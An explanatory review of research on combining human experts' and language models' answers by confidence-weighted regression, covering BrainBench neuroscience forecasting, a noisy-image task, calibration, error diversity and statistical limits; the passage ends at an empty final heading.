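# Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues on combining human and language-model judgments by confidence

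## The research question and the prediction task

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked whether human experts can improve the forecasts of a machine that outperforms them. They were mainly interested in large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The task was to predict the results of neuroscience experiments, which LLMs had already done better than neuroscientists. Yáñez and colleagues combined human and machine answers using a regression that weights each answer by its confidence, then tested whether the combined answer was right more often than the machine's own.

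Luo and colleagues consider a team successful if it achieves complementarity, which means that it is more accurate than its best member alone. Suppose an expert is right on 70 cases out of 100 and an LLM on 80. A team that gets 78 right does better than the expert but worse than the LLM, so it would need more than 80 to achieve complementarity. This is possible because the expert may know the answer to some of the 20 cases that the LLM gets wrong. It is difficult to identify those cases without knowing the answers, so the team uses confidence as a guide.

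### Authors and versions

Felipe Yáñez, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior in Bonn, led the study, according to the institute's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*. The paper's contribution statement lists Yáñez and Bradley Love, the supervisor, as having conceived the work. They developed the method with Xiaoliang Luo. Yáñez and Luo did the investigation, and Yáñez wrote the draft, which Luo and Love helped revise. Omar Valerio Minero, also in Bonn, provided resources with Yáñez. Luo worked at University College London, as did Love before moving to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

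Luo played a larger part in the earlier study that this one builds on. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built the forecasting test and collected the human answers that the teams later used. The March 2024 preprint of that study lists the contributors to each task in order of contribution, and Luo comes first for the writing, model evaluation, data analysis and overall conception. The list also has an entry for "human-machine teaming", with Yáñez ahead of Luo and Love, so the team idea was part of the project from early on.

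The paper on teams changed considerably before it reached a journal. In the first preprint, of 15 August 2024, Yáñez and colleagues (2024) tested their method only on neuroscience forecasts. A revision of 2 April 2025 added a second task, in which people and image classifiers name the object in a noisy photograph, and a no-confidence variant, which is the same regression with every confidence set to 1 so that only the choices count. The first version lacked this variant, so readers could not tell whether the teams gained from the confidence ratings or simply from having one more vote. A third version followed on 10 October 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published the paper on 20 November 2025.

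### BrainBench

In the forecasting test, BrainBench, the test-taker sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract and picks the real one. Each test case pairs an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 with a version that Luo and colleagues altered. They kept the background and methods and changed as few words in the results as possible to make the abstract report a different finding but still make sense.

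In a made-up example, researchers give mice a drug that blocks a potassium channel in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and then let the mice learn a maze. In the real abstract, the drug increases the firing of hippocampal neurons, and this increase goes along with fewer wrong turns. In the altered version, "increases" becomes "decreases". "This increase" must also become "this decrease", or anyone could spot the fake without knowing any neuroscience. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a neuroscientist might reason that potassium currents tend to quiet a neuron, so blocking them should raise its firing, and pick the first version.

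An LLM takes the same test without anyone asking it a question. The researchers feed it each abstract separately, after a line telling it that it is a neuroscientist with deep knowledge of the field, and measure the perplexity of the text. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower means less surprising. An LLM reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For an abstract X of t tokens, the perplexity is

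PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over the tokens. This is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a typical token, with "typical" meaning the geometric mean. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that foresaw every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the size of the difference counts as its confidence. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a later study that used the same test, gives an illustration with perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173. If those were the values for the "increases" and "decreases" versions of the maze study, the typical token would have a probability of about 0.69 in the first and 0.46 in the second. The model's choice would be "increases", with a confidence of 0.714.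 If the second value were 1.462, the choice would be the same but the confidence would be only 0.003. The two versions share most of their words, so any difference in perplexity must come from the altered words and how well the rest of the text fits them.

This method requires access to the model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues therefore used models whose weights are public, and warn that prompting a chatbot for an answer may give less reliable judgments.

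### The 2024 result

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter, and kept the 171 who passed their checks. These experts varied widely in seniority and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or academic staff and 18 people who had not yet started a doctorate. On average, the group had 10.1 years of experience in neuroscience. On the 200 test cases written by neuroscientists, the experts averaged 63.4% and the 15 LLMs averaged 81.4%, with every model beating the human average.

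Working outside their specialty seems to explain little of the experts' poor performance. Participants rated their own expertise on each case, and when Luo and colleagues kept only the answers in the top fifth of those ratings, accuracy rose from 63.4% to just 66.2%, leaving most of the gap with the language models. But the study excluded anyone who reported using outside resources, so the 63.4% reflects what neuroscientists can judge from memory. A scientist planning an experiment would read up on the question first, and nobody measured how much that would help.

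Another worry is that the models had already seen the abstracts in training. Several checks speak against this, though they are not equally strong:

- Llama 2, the family of models from Meta that later joined the teams, has training data that ends in September 2022, before any of the abstracts appeared in the journal. Earlier preprints of the same studies could still have slipped in. In that case the models should have found abstracts from early 2023 easier than later ones, and Luo and colleagues found no such correlation.
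- The researchers also compared how well an ordinary compression program handles a text with how surprising the text is to the LLM. A passage that is hard to compress but unsurprising to the model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. But articles known to be in a model's training data did not show it either, so the check mostly catches texts that a model has met many times.
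- The most convincing check is a small LLM that the group trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench. It still beat the experts.

The models also don't seem to succeed by noticing clumsy edits. Their accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing the altered results, without the background and methods. Most of the information the models use must therefore lie in how the result fits the rest of the study.

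### What the task leaves out

Choosing between two finished abstracts is a much narrower task than forecasting an open result. In the maze example, somebody has already decided that the firing of hippocampal neurons is what matters, and that it goes either up or down. A scientist who has only a study design doesn't know which measurement will be interesting, how large the effect will be, or whether there will be one. Luo and colleagues present the binary choice as a first step, and leave it to future systems to generate possible results and judge how likely each one is.

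Later tests with other question formats suggest that the difference is large. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 prediction questions from physics, biology and chemistry studies that appeared after March 2025. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The models' accuracy generally fell from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers, and fell again for numerical answers. These figures can't be compared directly with the 81.4% on BrainBench because the fields, models and scoring differ, but the drop between formats occurs within a single test.

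Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found something similar for scientific advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from a list 79.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When it had to propose an approach itself, it scored about 5 out of 10. When asked whether a given advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. That last question also has only two possible answers, so the number of options can't fully explain the difference in performance. BrainBench lets the model compare a real result with a false one, which a yes-or-no question about the future does not.

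BrainBench is still a reasonable test of human-machine teams, because humans and machines judge the same two abstracts, each answer is clearly right or wrong, and both sides give a measure of confidence. But a higher score shows only that a team is better at recognising a result, and whether it would also be better at producing one is untested.

### What enters the teams

Yáñez and colleagues used BrainBench's second set of 100 test cases, not the 200 cases behind the 63.4% and 81.4%. GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, altered the abstracts in this second set under instructions much like those for the human writers, and people and GPT-4 then checked the quality. Of these 100 alterations, 8 matched the human-written version of the same abstract word for word. The 171 experts had answered cases from both sets in the same sitting.

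Each expert saw three of the 100 cases. For each case, they picked a version and then set a slider that ran from lower to higher confidence, which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The study excluded answers about abstracts that the participant recognised and answers given in under five seconds. This left 503 of a possible 513 answers, with between 2 and 9 per case.

The machine teammates are three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). As in the maze example, each model chooses the option with the lower perplexity, and its confidence is the absolute difference between the two perplexities. A model's perplexities don't change from one expert to the next, so the same machine answer is combined with every human answer to a case. Each case therefore counts once in the scores for every human answer it received, which gives a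 case with nine answers more weight than a case with two.

The word "team" could mislead, because the experts and models answered without seeing each other's choices, and a regression combined their answers afterwards. The "human teammate" represents the kind of neuroscientist who signed up for the study. Its answers come from different people in different cases, since three answers per expert are far too few to judge any individual by.

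Yáñez and colleagues chose both the cases and the models to keep the gap between humans and machines small. They took the GPT-4 cases because the LLMs' lead over the experts was smaller there than on the expert-written ones. They also passed over the best-performing models on BrainBench and used chat models, which Luo and colleagues had found to score a few percentage points below the base models they come from. They reasoned that a vastly superior teammate may leave no room for complementarity, and in the extreme case a team cannot improve on a forecaster who is never wrong.

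The supplement to the first preprint partly shows how small the gap became. In it, Yáñez and colleagues sort the 503 human answers into three levels of confidence and give the accuracy for each. The percentages correspond to 110 correct answers out of 174 at low confidence, 123 out of 185 at moderate confidence and 118 out of 144 at high confidence. Overall, 351 of the 503 answers were correct, or about 69.8%, which is more than six points above the same people's accuracy on the expert-written cases. The three Llama models still did better. In the published paper, Yáñez and colleagues describe the models' lead on these cases as "clearly superior" in one place and as "a small margin" in another.

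## How separate judgments become one answer

Each teammate supplies a choice and a confidence for every test case. Yáñez and colleagues combine these using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting which of two possibilities is true. They turn each choice and its confidence into a single number, add up the numbers using weights, and convert the total into a probability.

### The confidence-weighted model

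The two abstracts in a test case are labeled option one and option two in an arbitrary order. A teammate's signed confidence is their confidence with a plus sign for choosing option one or a minus sign for choosing option two. In the maze example, suppose option one is the abstract in which the drug increases firing. An expert who picks it and sets the slider to 80 contributes +80. An LLM that picks the "decreases" version with a perplexity difference of 0.4 contributes −0.4.

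For a team of one human and one machine, the regression computes the sum

S = β_I + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the human and the machine, and β_H and β_M are their weights. The intercept β_I is a constant that doesn't depend on anyone's answer. Each further teammate adds one more weight and one more term. The logistic function then converts the sum into the probability that option one is the real abstract:

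p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5. The team picks option one if the sum is positive and option two if it is negative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intercept is 0, the human's weight is 0.02 and the LLM's weight is 1.5. The expert at +80 contributes 0.02 × 80 = 1.6, and the LLM at −0.4 contributes 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6. The sum is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73, so the team gives the human's answer. If the expert had set the slider to +20 and the LLM's signed perplexity difference had been −1.2, the contributions would have been 0.4 and −1.8. The sum would be −1.4 and the probability 0.20, so the team would give the LLM's answer.

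If both members had picked option one in the first case, the sum would have been 2.2 and the probability 0.90. The team would have been more confident but would have made the same choice as both members. With positive weights and no intercept, a team of two can therefore improve on its better member only when the two disagree.

The weights convert slider points and perplexity differences into the same unit, the logarithm of the odds, so that they can be added. In the first example, the expert's 1.6 multiplies the odds of option one by e^1.6, or about 5, and the LLM's −0.6 multiplies them by about 0.55. Starting from even odds, this gives about 2.7 to 1, the same probability of 0.73 as before. If the software had recorded the slider from 0.01 to 1, a weight of 2 would have had the same effect as 0.02. So a weight of 1.5 for the LLM and 0.02 for the expert doesn't mean that the LLM's judgment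 counts 75 times as much.

Yáñez and colleagues point out that, apart from the scale, a fitted weight reflects the teammate's accuracy and calibration. Fitting the regression finds the weights that make the known correct answers most probable. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight near zero, because their signed confidence points to the wrong option as often as to the right one. An expert who is usually right but just as confident when wrong gets a lower weight than one who has low confidence when wrong.

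Each member's weight also depends on who else is on the team, because the regression fits all the weights together. Two LLMs that nearly always agree provide much the same evidence, so the regression can divide the weight between them. Adding up two separately fitted models would count that evidence twice.

### Why a team of two needs confidence

In the no-confidence variant, each signed confidence is either +1 or −1, so it records only a vote. Suppose the weights are now 0.8 for the human and 1.1 for the LLM, with no intercept. If the human votes for option one and the LLM for option two, the sum is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the team gives the LLM's answer. If they swap votes, the sum is +0.3, and the team again gives the LLM's answer. When they agree, the team gives their shared answer.

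The team therefore gives the LLM's answer in every case and has the LLM's accuracy. If the human had the larger weight, the team would copy the human. Either way, the team cannot be more accurate than the member it copies, so complementarity is impossible. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers make the same point in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* about weighted majority votes between two predictors.

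An intercept changes this slightly but doesn't help. With an intercept of 0.4 and the same weights, the team would pick option one whenever the two disagreed. Since the order of the options is arbitrary, that is no better than choosing at random whom to believe.

If a second LLM with a weight of 0.9 joins, it and the human can outvote the first LLM by 1.7 to 1.1. Unlike a team of two, a team of three can therefore gain from votes alone, if the two weaker members tend to be right when they agree against the strongest.

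In a team of two, only one member's confidence needs to vary. If the human's vote always counts for 0.8 and the LLM's counts for 1.5 times its perplexity difference, the LLM's answer wins whenever that difference exceeds about 0.53, and the human's answer wins otherwise. Kerrigan and colleagues tested a related method that combines a person's label with an image classifier's probabilities. On one set of images, the humans were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On a second set, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. The method used no human confidence ratings, so all the information about how sure to be in a particular case came from the classifier.

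### The Bayesian model

The regression simplifies a model by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They developed it for naming objects in noisy photographs, a task that Yáñez and colleagues later reused. The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of possible values for each unknown quantity and narrows that range using the data.

Steyvers and colleagues assume that for each image, the human and the machine each have a score for every possible label. The correct label tends to score higher than the others, and the size of this gap measures how well the human or the machine can tell labels apart. The human's and machine's scores are correlated, so an image that is easy for one is often easy for the other. The researchers can work out the machine's scores from the probabilities it gives to the labels. They can't see the human's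 scores, only the label the person picks and how confident the person reports being. The person usually picks the label with the highest score, and cutpoints turn that score into a rating of low, medium or high confidence.

The researchers give the model the correct labels for some of the images. A sampling procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo then generates many combinations of parameters and missing labels. Combinations that fit the data better appear more often. The team's answer for a new image is the label that appears most often.

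This looks very different from a weighted sum, but with two options the two methods are closely related. Suppose the researchers could see the human's scores too, and considered both options equally likely at the start. The log-odds of option one would then be a weighted sum of two numbers, namely each member's score for option one minus their score for option two. If both members' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the human's weight is

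w_H = (d_H − ρ × d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

where d_H and d_M are the gaps between the average scores for correct and incorrect labels, and ρ is the correlation between the human's and the machine's scores. For example, let the human's gap be 1 and the machine's 1.5. With no correlation, the human's weight is 1. With a correlation of 0.4 it falls to 0.48, and at two thirds it reaches zero, so the human adds nothing. The regression puts signed confidences in place of the score differences and fits the weights directly, without estimating the correlation.

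On images with little noise, Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. On the noisiest images, their human-machine pairs averaged 63.6% accuracy without confidence scores and 72.2% with scores from both members. The machine's scores helped more than the human's, probably because the machine rates all 16 labels and the human rates only the chosen one.

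### How the two methods compare

The regression takes seconds on a desktop computer. Yáñez and colleagues put the Bayesian model's running time at 12 to 13 days in their April 2025 revision, but in the published paper they say only that it is orders of magnitude slower.

The regression is also easier to extend to larger teams. Steyvers and colleagues write that their framework can handle any number of members, but they used it only for pairs. A direct extension would need a correlation for every pair of members, or six for a team of four. The regression needs one weight per member plus the intercept.

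To run the Bayesian model on BrainBench, Yáñez and colleagues had to adapt the data. They converted the perplexities into probabilities, so a difference of 0.4 between the two options becomes 0.60 and 0.40. They also divided the experts' slider ratings into three confidence levels, with cutoffs at 33 and 66, because 100 levels would have taken too much computing.

They then compared the methods on all six two-member teams, three pairing the human with an LLM and three pairing two LLMs. The regression was more accurate on average (Welch's t = 2.91, p < 0.01). This test treats the six teams as independent, but they are drawn from only four members, so the p-value is a rough guide at best.

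Yáñez and colleagues were surprised that the simpler method did better, and suggest that grouping the confidence ratings into levels may have hurt the Bayesian model's performance. Ratings of 34 and 66, for example, fall in the same level, so the model loses the difference between them. The image task partly tests this idea, because people there gave their confidence in three levels to begin with and the Bayesian model lost no detail. On images with little noise, the two methods did about equally well for human-machine teams, which fits the suggestion.

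But the regression did better for pairs of machines on those images (Welch's t = 3.75, p < 0.001), and the model of Steyvers and colleagues doesn't cut machine scores into levels, so something else must have contributed. One candidate is the short sampling run. The April 2025 revision lists three chains and only 25 samples, which leaves a lot of room for chance in the results. Rerunning the comparison with more samples would help show whether the regression is inherently more accurate.

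### Extensions that made no difference

Yáñez and colleagues also tried making the regression more complex. Their first extension deals with a teammate who is accurate but whose confidence is uninformative. The basic regression gives such a teammate too little weight, because some of their errors come with very high confidence. The extension replaces each confidence x with

f(x) = 1 + (x − 1) / (1 + α × |x − 1|)

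where α is a number for each teammate that controls how much to flatten the confidence ratings. If α is 0, the formula returns x and nothing changes. As α grows, every rating moves towards 1, and in the extreme the teammate simply casts a vote. With an α of 0.1, for instance, slider ratings of 80 and 20 become about 9.9 and 7.6. The first rating was four times the second and is now only about 1.3 times as large.

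On BrainBench, the extension with the best values of α did no better than the basic regression (Welch's t = 0.05, p = 0.96). Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for both the experts and the LLMs, so there was little to correct. The extension might still help a team with an accurate member whose confidence is close to random.

The second extension adds interaction terms, which are products of the teammates' signed confidences, such as x_H × x_M. These could capture patterns that a plain sum misses, but they didn't improve the teams either. Yáñez and colleagues think simpler versions work better with noisy data, and that complex ones might do better with more and cleaner data.

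In a team of two, the product of the members' signed confidences can't help choose between options in an arbitrary order, however much data there is. The product is positive when both members choose option one and also when both choose option two, because two negatives multiply to a positive. It shows whether they agree, but not on which option. Squared confidences don't show which option was chosen either. A product of three signed confidences changes sign when the options swap places, so it could carry useful information in a larger team.

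### Testing and the need for known answers

A regression can look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same cases they used to fit it. Yáñez and colleagues therefore used leave-one-out cross-validation. They set aside one test case with all its human answers, fitted the weights on the other 99, and used those weights to predict the answers for the remaining case. They repeated this for all 100 cases, which gave one prediction for each of the 503 human answers.

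Luo and colleagues removed all the answers to a case together, which kept information about that case out of the data used to fit the regression. If they had removed only one of a case's nine answers, the data would still have included the other eight, with the same perplexities and the same correct option. As a further check, they shuffled the predicted answers at random, and accuracy fell to about chance. Other ways of splitting the data gave consistent results.

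The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior writes that the method "only requires that each can express confidence in their decisions". That is all the teammates have to do, but whoever combines their answers also needs past cases with known correct answers to fit the weights. On BrainBench, these cases come from published abstracts. A laboratory that wanted to forecast its own experiments would need similar questions that its experts and its LLM had already answered and whose results were known. If it switched to an LLM with a different typical range of perplexity differences, it would have to run the old questions through the new model and fit the weights again.

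The number of cases needed may be small. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten images with known labels could be enough for their method, and they also developed a version that needs none. They warn that logistic regression needs much more labelled data than their preferred methods, but their regression had 120 parameters for a task with 10 labels, whereas the regression for a human-LLM pair on BrainBench has three. It is unclear how few cases would be enough for scientific forecasts, because the people in their image tasks were right more than 90% of the time and the neuroscientists only about 70%.

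## When adding a human helped, and why

Yáñez and colleagues give two conditions, which they call calibration and diversity, under which a weaker teammate can still improve a team. Calibration means that members are more accurate when they are more confident, and diversity means that they make mistakes on different test cases. Both conditions held on BrainBench, but the experts' confidence ratings were less informative than the word "calibrated" suggests.

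### Calibration

Yáñez and colleagues found that experts were right 63.2% of the time at low confidence, 66.5% at moderate confidence and 81.9% at high confidence. The difference between low and moderate is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The 15.4-point rise from moderate to high is about three standard errors. High confidence is therefore useful evidence that an expert is right, but a confidence slider set at 50 is little better evidence than one set at 20.

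Luo and colleagues tested calibration by sorting each model's answers by confidence, dividing them into 20 equal-sized bins, and checking whether accuracy rose from the lowest bin to the highest. It did for all the models and for the human experts. In statistics, calibration usually has a stricter meaning. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Neither the experts' slider ratings nor the models' differences in perplexity were probabilities, so they could not have met this standard.

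This looser property matters more than the strict one when combining answers. An expert who is right on 70% of cases and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the strict sense, but the team can't use her ratings to decide which of her answers to trust. A second expert reports 95% confidence on cases where he is right 80% of the time, and 60% on cases where he is right half the time. He is overconfident throughout, but his more confident answers are more often right. A regression can correct for his overconfidence by giving him a smaller weight. It can't make the first expert's ratings more useful, because they are all the same.

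Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, study this ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance at telling the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The neuroscientists' counts at the three confidence levels give about 0.59, with ties counted as half, which is a weak signal. The full 100-point slider might give a somewhat different value.

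Li and Steyvers also derive a formula for the accuracy of a two-member team that follows the machine when the machine's confidence is above a switch point and the human otherwise. At the switch point, the two are equally likely to be right. Suppose a human is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. According to the formula, a machine with 80% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.58 brings the team to about 80.1%, almost no gain over the machine alone. A machine with only 75% accuracy but a sensitivity of 0.86 brings it to about 83.6%. The team does better with the less accurate machine because most of that machine's errors come with low confidence, and the team follows the human in those cases.

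Li and Steyvers tested the formula on 4,000 human-machine pairs, using the same noisy photographs as Yáñez and colleagues. Predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.92. Pairs did better when the human's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even after Li and Steyvers adjusted for both members' accuracy.

### Diversity of errors

The 83.6% in that example depends on the human still being right 70% of the time when the machine is unsure. If the same cases were hard for both, the human would do worse on the cases where the team needed help. In the opening example, the expert is right on 70 cases out of 100 and the LLM on 80. If their errors were independent, the expert would be right on about 14 of the LLM's 20 mistakes. If the expert also got all 20 wrong, adding the expert would not help.

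Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 expert-written cases from easy to hard, separately for each LLM and for the humans. A case was easy for an LLM if the false abstract had a much higher perplexity than the real one, and easy for humans if most of them got it right. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.75 between two LLMs and only 0.15 between an LLM and the humans.

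Part of this difference comes from measurement noise. Only about five experts answered each case, so the share who got it right is a rough guide to its difficulty. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, and an LLM's perplexities have no noise of this kind. But it probably doesn't explain most of the difference. If the true difficulty of the cases varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.15 to about 0.21. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would rise to about 0.35, still less than half the correlation between LLMs.

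Yáñez and colleagues found the same pattern in the 100 cases used for the teams. The three Llama models correlated more strongly with each other than with the experts.

### The BrainBench teams

One human and three LLMs can form 15 teams, counting each member alone as a team. Seven contain only LLMs, seven combine the human with one or more LLMs, and one is the human alone. Adding the human improved all seven LLM-only teams. The difference between the LLM-only and human-LLM teams was large compared with the variation within each group (Welch's t = 8.24, p < 0.0001).

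Pairing an LLM with a human also worked better than pairing it with a second LLM (t(2) = 10.39, p < 0.01), even though the second LLM was more accurate than the human. This is expected if diversity matters, because a second Llama model mostly repeats the first one's evidence, while the expert knows different things. All three models are from the Llama family, so they may be unusually poorly suited to being paired with each other. But the average correlation of 0.75 came from 15 LLMs of several families, which suggests that mixing families would help only to a limited extent.

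It is harder to say how much the human added, because Yáñez and colleagues show the team accuracies only in a chart. The text gives test results, but a t-value doesn't measure the size of a gain in percentage points. Seven teams that all improved by two points could produce a larger t than seven that improved by between two and fifteen.

### Removing confidence

To test whether confidence caused the gain, Yáñez and colleagues ran the no-confidence variant, in which each member casts a weighted vote without stating confidence. Human-LLM teams were no longer reliably better than LLM-only teams (t = 0.38, one-sided p = 0.36; the two-sided value would be about 0.71), and teams in general did worse than they had with confidence included (t = 3.16, p < 0.01).

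This is good evidence that confidence matters on BrainBench, but the result was partly guaranteed. Three of the seven comparisons added a human to a single LLM, and a team of two can't beat its better member using votes alone. Only the four larger teams could have gained from votes, and Luo and colleagues don't test them separately.

The test also doesn't show whose confidence matters. The variant removes both the experts' slider ratings and the LLMs' perplexity differences, and a team of two can gain if only one member's confidence varies. The LLM's confidence might have accounted for most of the gain by showing when to turn to the human. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior writes that a human helped "only when confidence ratings were included", which sounds as if the experts' ratings made the difference. Setting only the experts' confidence to 1 and leaving the LLMs' as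 it was could settle this. If the teams still gained, it would be enough to ask experts for a choice without a rating.

### The image task

The second task uses 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 classes, such as bears, boats and chairs. The researchers who built the dataset distorted the photographs with phase noise, which blurs outlines by randomly shifting each of the waves of light and dark that make up an image. Yáñez and colleagues used a low and a high level of noise. At each level, the 145 participants together gave over 7,200 answers. The models in the human-machine teams were five image classifiers: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. Each assigns a probability to all 16 labels and outputs the most probable one.

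Humans were more accurate than the classifiers at low noise, but most classifiers were more accurate than humans at high noise. The high-noise images are therefore the closer parallel to BrainBench. For those images, Yáñez and colleagues formed 15 machine-only teams, five with one classifier and ten with two. Adding a human improved every team (Welch's t = 4.70, p < 0.0001). At low noise, both human-machine teams and teams of two machines achieved complementarity.

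Removing confidence had a very different effect here than on BrainBench:

| Comparison | BrainBench | High-noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine against machine-only teams, with confidence | Humans helped (t = 8.24) | Humans helped (t = 4.70) |
| The same comparison, without confidence | No reliable difference (t = 0.38) | Humans still helped (t = 2.80) |
| Effect of removing confidence | Teams did worse (t = 3.16) | No difference for human-machine teams (t = 0.29); machine-only pairs did better (t = 2.58) |

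Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' scores, which bunch near the top of the scale. If a classifier gives 0.97 to one answer and 0.99 to another, its signed confidences are almost the same as two plain votes, so the regression has little variation in confidence to use.

The number of labels probably matters too. The rule that two voters can't beat the better one holds on BrainBench because labels like "option one" have no meaning of their own. When labels are meaningful, a voter may be more reliable on some than on others. For example, people who answer "bear" might nearly always be right, while a classifier often mistakes bears for dogs. For more than two labels, Yáñez and colleagues used multinomial regression, which can have separate weights for each label. It could learn to favor a human's "bear" over the classifier's "dog", and to favor the classifier on trucks and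 cars. A human-machine pair can thus improve on both members without confidence ratings.

Neither point explains why machine-only pairs did better without confidence. One possible reason is how the published paper defines the regression inputs. A classifier's chosen label enters with its probability, and every other label enters with its probability and a minus sign. Suppose a classifier gives 0.50 to "truck", 0.45 to "car" and 0.001 to "bear". The inputs would be +0.50, −0.45 and −0.001, so a positive weight would count much more strongly against "car" than against "bear", even though the classifier rated "car" far more likely. The no-confidence variant avoids this problem because both labels get −1. If the code follows the published definition, this could explain some of the drop in performance.

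The classifiers' scores do contain useful information. Steyvers and colleagues, using their Bayesian model, gained more than eight points from confidence scores on images with the same high level of noise. Li and Steyvers also found the scores useful after replacing each one with the classifier's accuracy at that score, so it didn't matter that the raw scores were close together. The image results therefore suggest that the regression makes poor use of bunched scores, but they don't show that confidence is irrelevant to recognising objects.

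### Limits of the statistics

The very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. As in the comparison with the Bayesian model, the teams share members, and all seven human-LLM teams on BrainBench use the same 503 human answers. If the experts happened to do well on the cases that the LLMs got wrong, all seven teams would benefit from the same luck. Seven improvements out of seven are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be with seven separate groups of experts. The 15 human-machine teams in the image task overlap in the same way.

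The number of cases is another limit. The error bars on the BrainBench charts treat each team's accuracy as an average over 503 evaluations, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy. But repeating an LLM's one answer for every expert who saw the case adds no information about the LLM. With 100 cases, the standard error of the LLM's accuracy is at least 4 points. The uncertainty about the human's contribution may be smaller, because a team and its LLM face the same cases and differ only where the human changes the answer. The data and code are public, so anyone could estimate that uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 100 cases at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to a case together, and recomputing the gain.

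Each team includes only one expert's answer, so the gain doesn't come from averaging a crowd. But the 171 experts share a single weight, even though people use confidence sliders differently. One person's 80 may express the same certainty as another's 50, yet the regression treats the first as 1.6 times as strong. A separate weight for each person would probably show a larger human contribution. The average gain is also a poor guide to what any particular neuroscientist would add. Li and Steyvers found clear differences between people in the image task, where some less accurate participants made better partners than more accurate ones because their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

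Despite these problems, the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding humans improved the machine-only teams in two tasks with different people, machines and kinds of questions, and the image task has many more cases than BrainBench. The size of the gain on BrainBench and the exact role of the experts' confidence are much less certain.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) seems at first to rule out this kind of success. Peng and colleagues consider strictly calibrated forecasters who give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident forecaster. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster, whatever the questions are. They prove that every reliable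 rule essentially always follows the same forecaster. It may switch only to another forecaster who is completely certain, because a calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of 0% or 100% is never wrong.

Averaging can fail, as in this small example based on the construction in their proof. Forecasters A and B judge nine questions, and the team answers yes if their average forecast is above 50%.

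| Questions | True answer | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. A says 75% eight times, and the answer is yes six of those times. B says 33% three times, and the answer is yes once. A gets seven of the nine questions right, B gets eight, and their average gets seven because it is wrong on the first two. If we add nine more questions with the roles of A and B swapped, each forecaster gets 15 of the 18 right, but their average gets only 14.

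Calibration describes each forecaster alone. A's 75% is correct on average over eight questions, but the answer is no whenever B says 33% at the same time. Nobody could know this from either forecaster's record alone. Someone with past questions that both had answered could see it and tell the team to say yes only when the average is above 60%. The team would then get all 18 questions right.

Learning from joint records in this way is one of two ways around the theorem that Peng and colleagues describe. The other requires the forecasters' predictions to be statistically independent, which nobody can guarantee for a human and a machine. Yáñez and colleagues use the first, since their regression fits all the members' weights together. The theorem also concerns only what a rule can guarantee, so a rule that fails on some set of questions can still do well on BrainBench.

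The regression only partly escapes this limit, however, because once its weights are set it is a fixed rule again, and on some possible sets of questions it would do worse than its worst member. Cross-validation shows that the weights work on a new case from the same collection, here abstracts from one journal in one year, altered by GPT-4. It can't show that they would work in another field or on questions written another way. The image task has more than two possible answers per question, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to such questions.

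## What the result says about humans in scientific decisions

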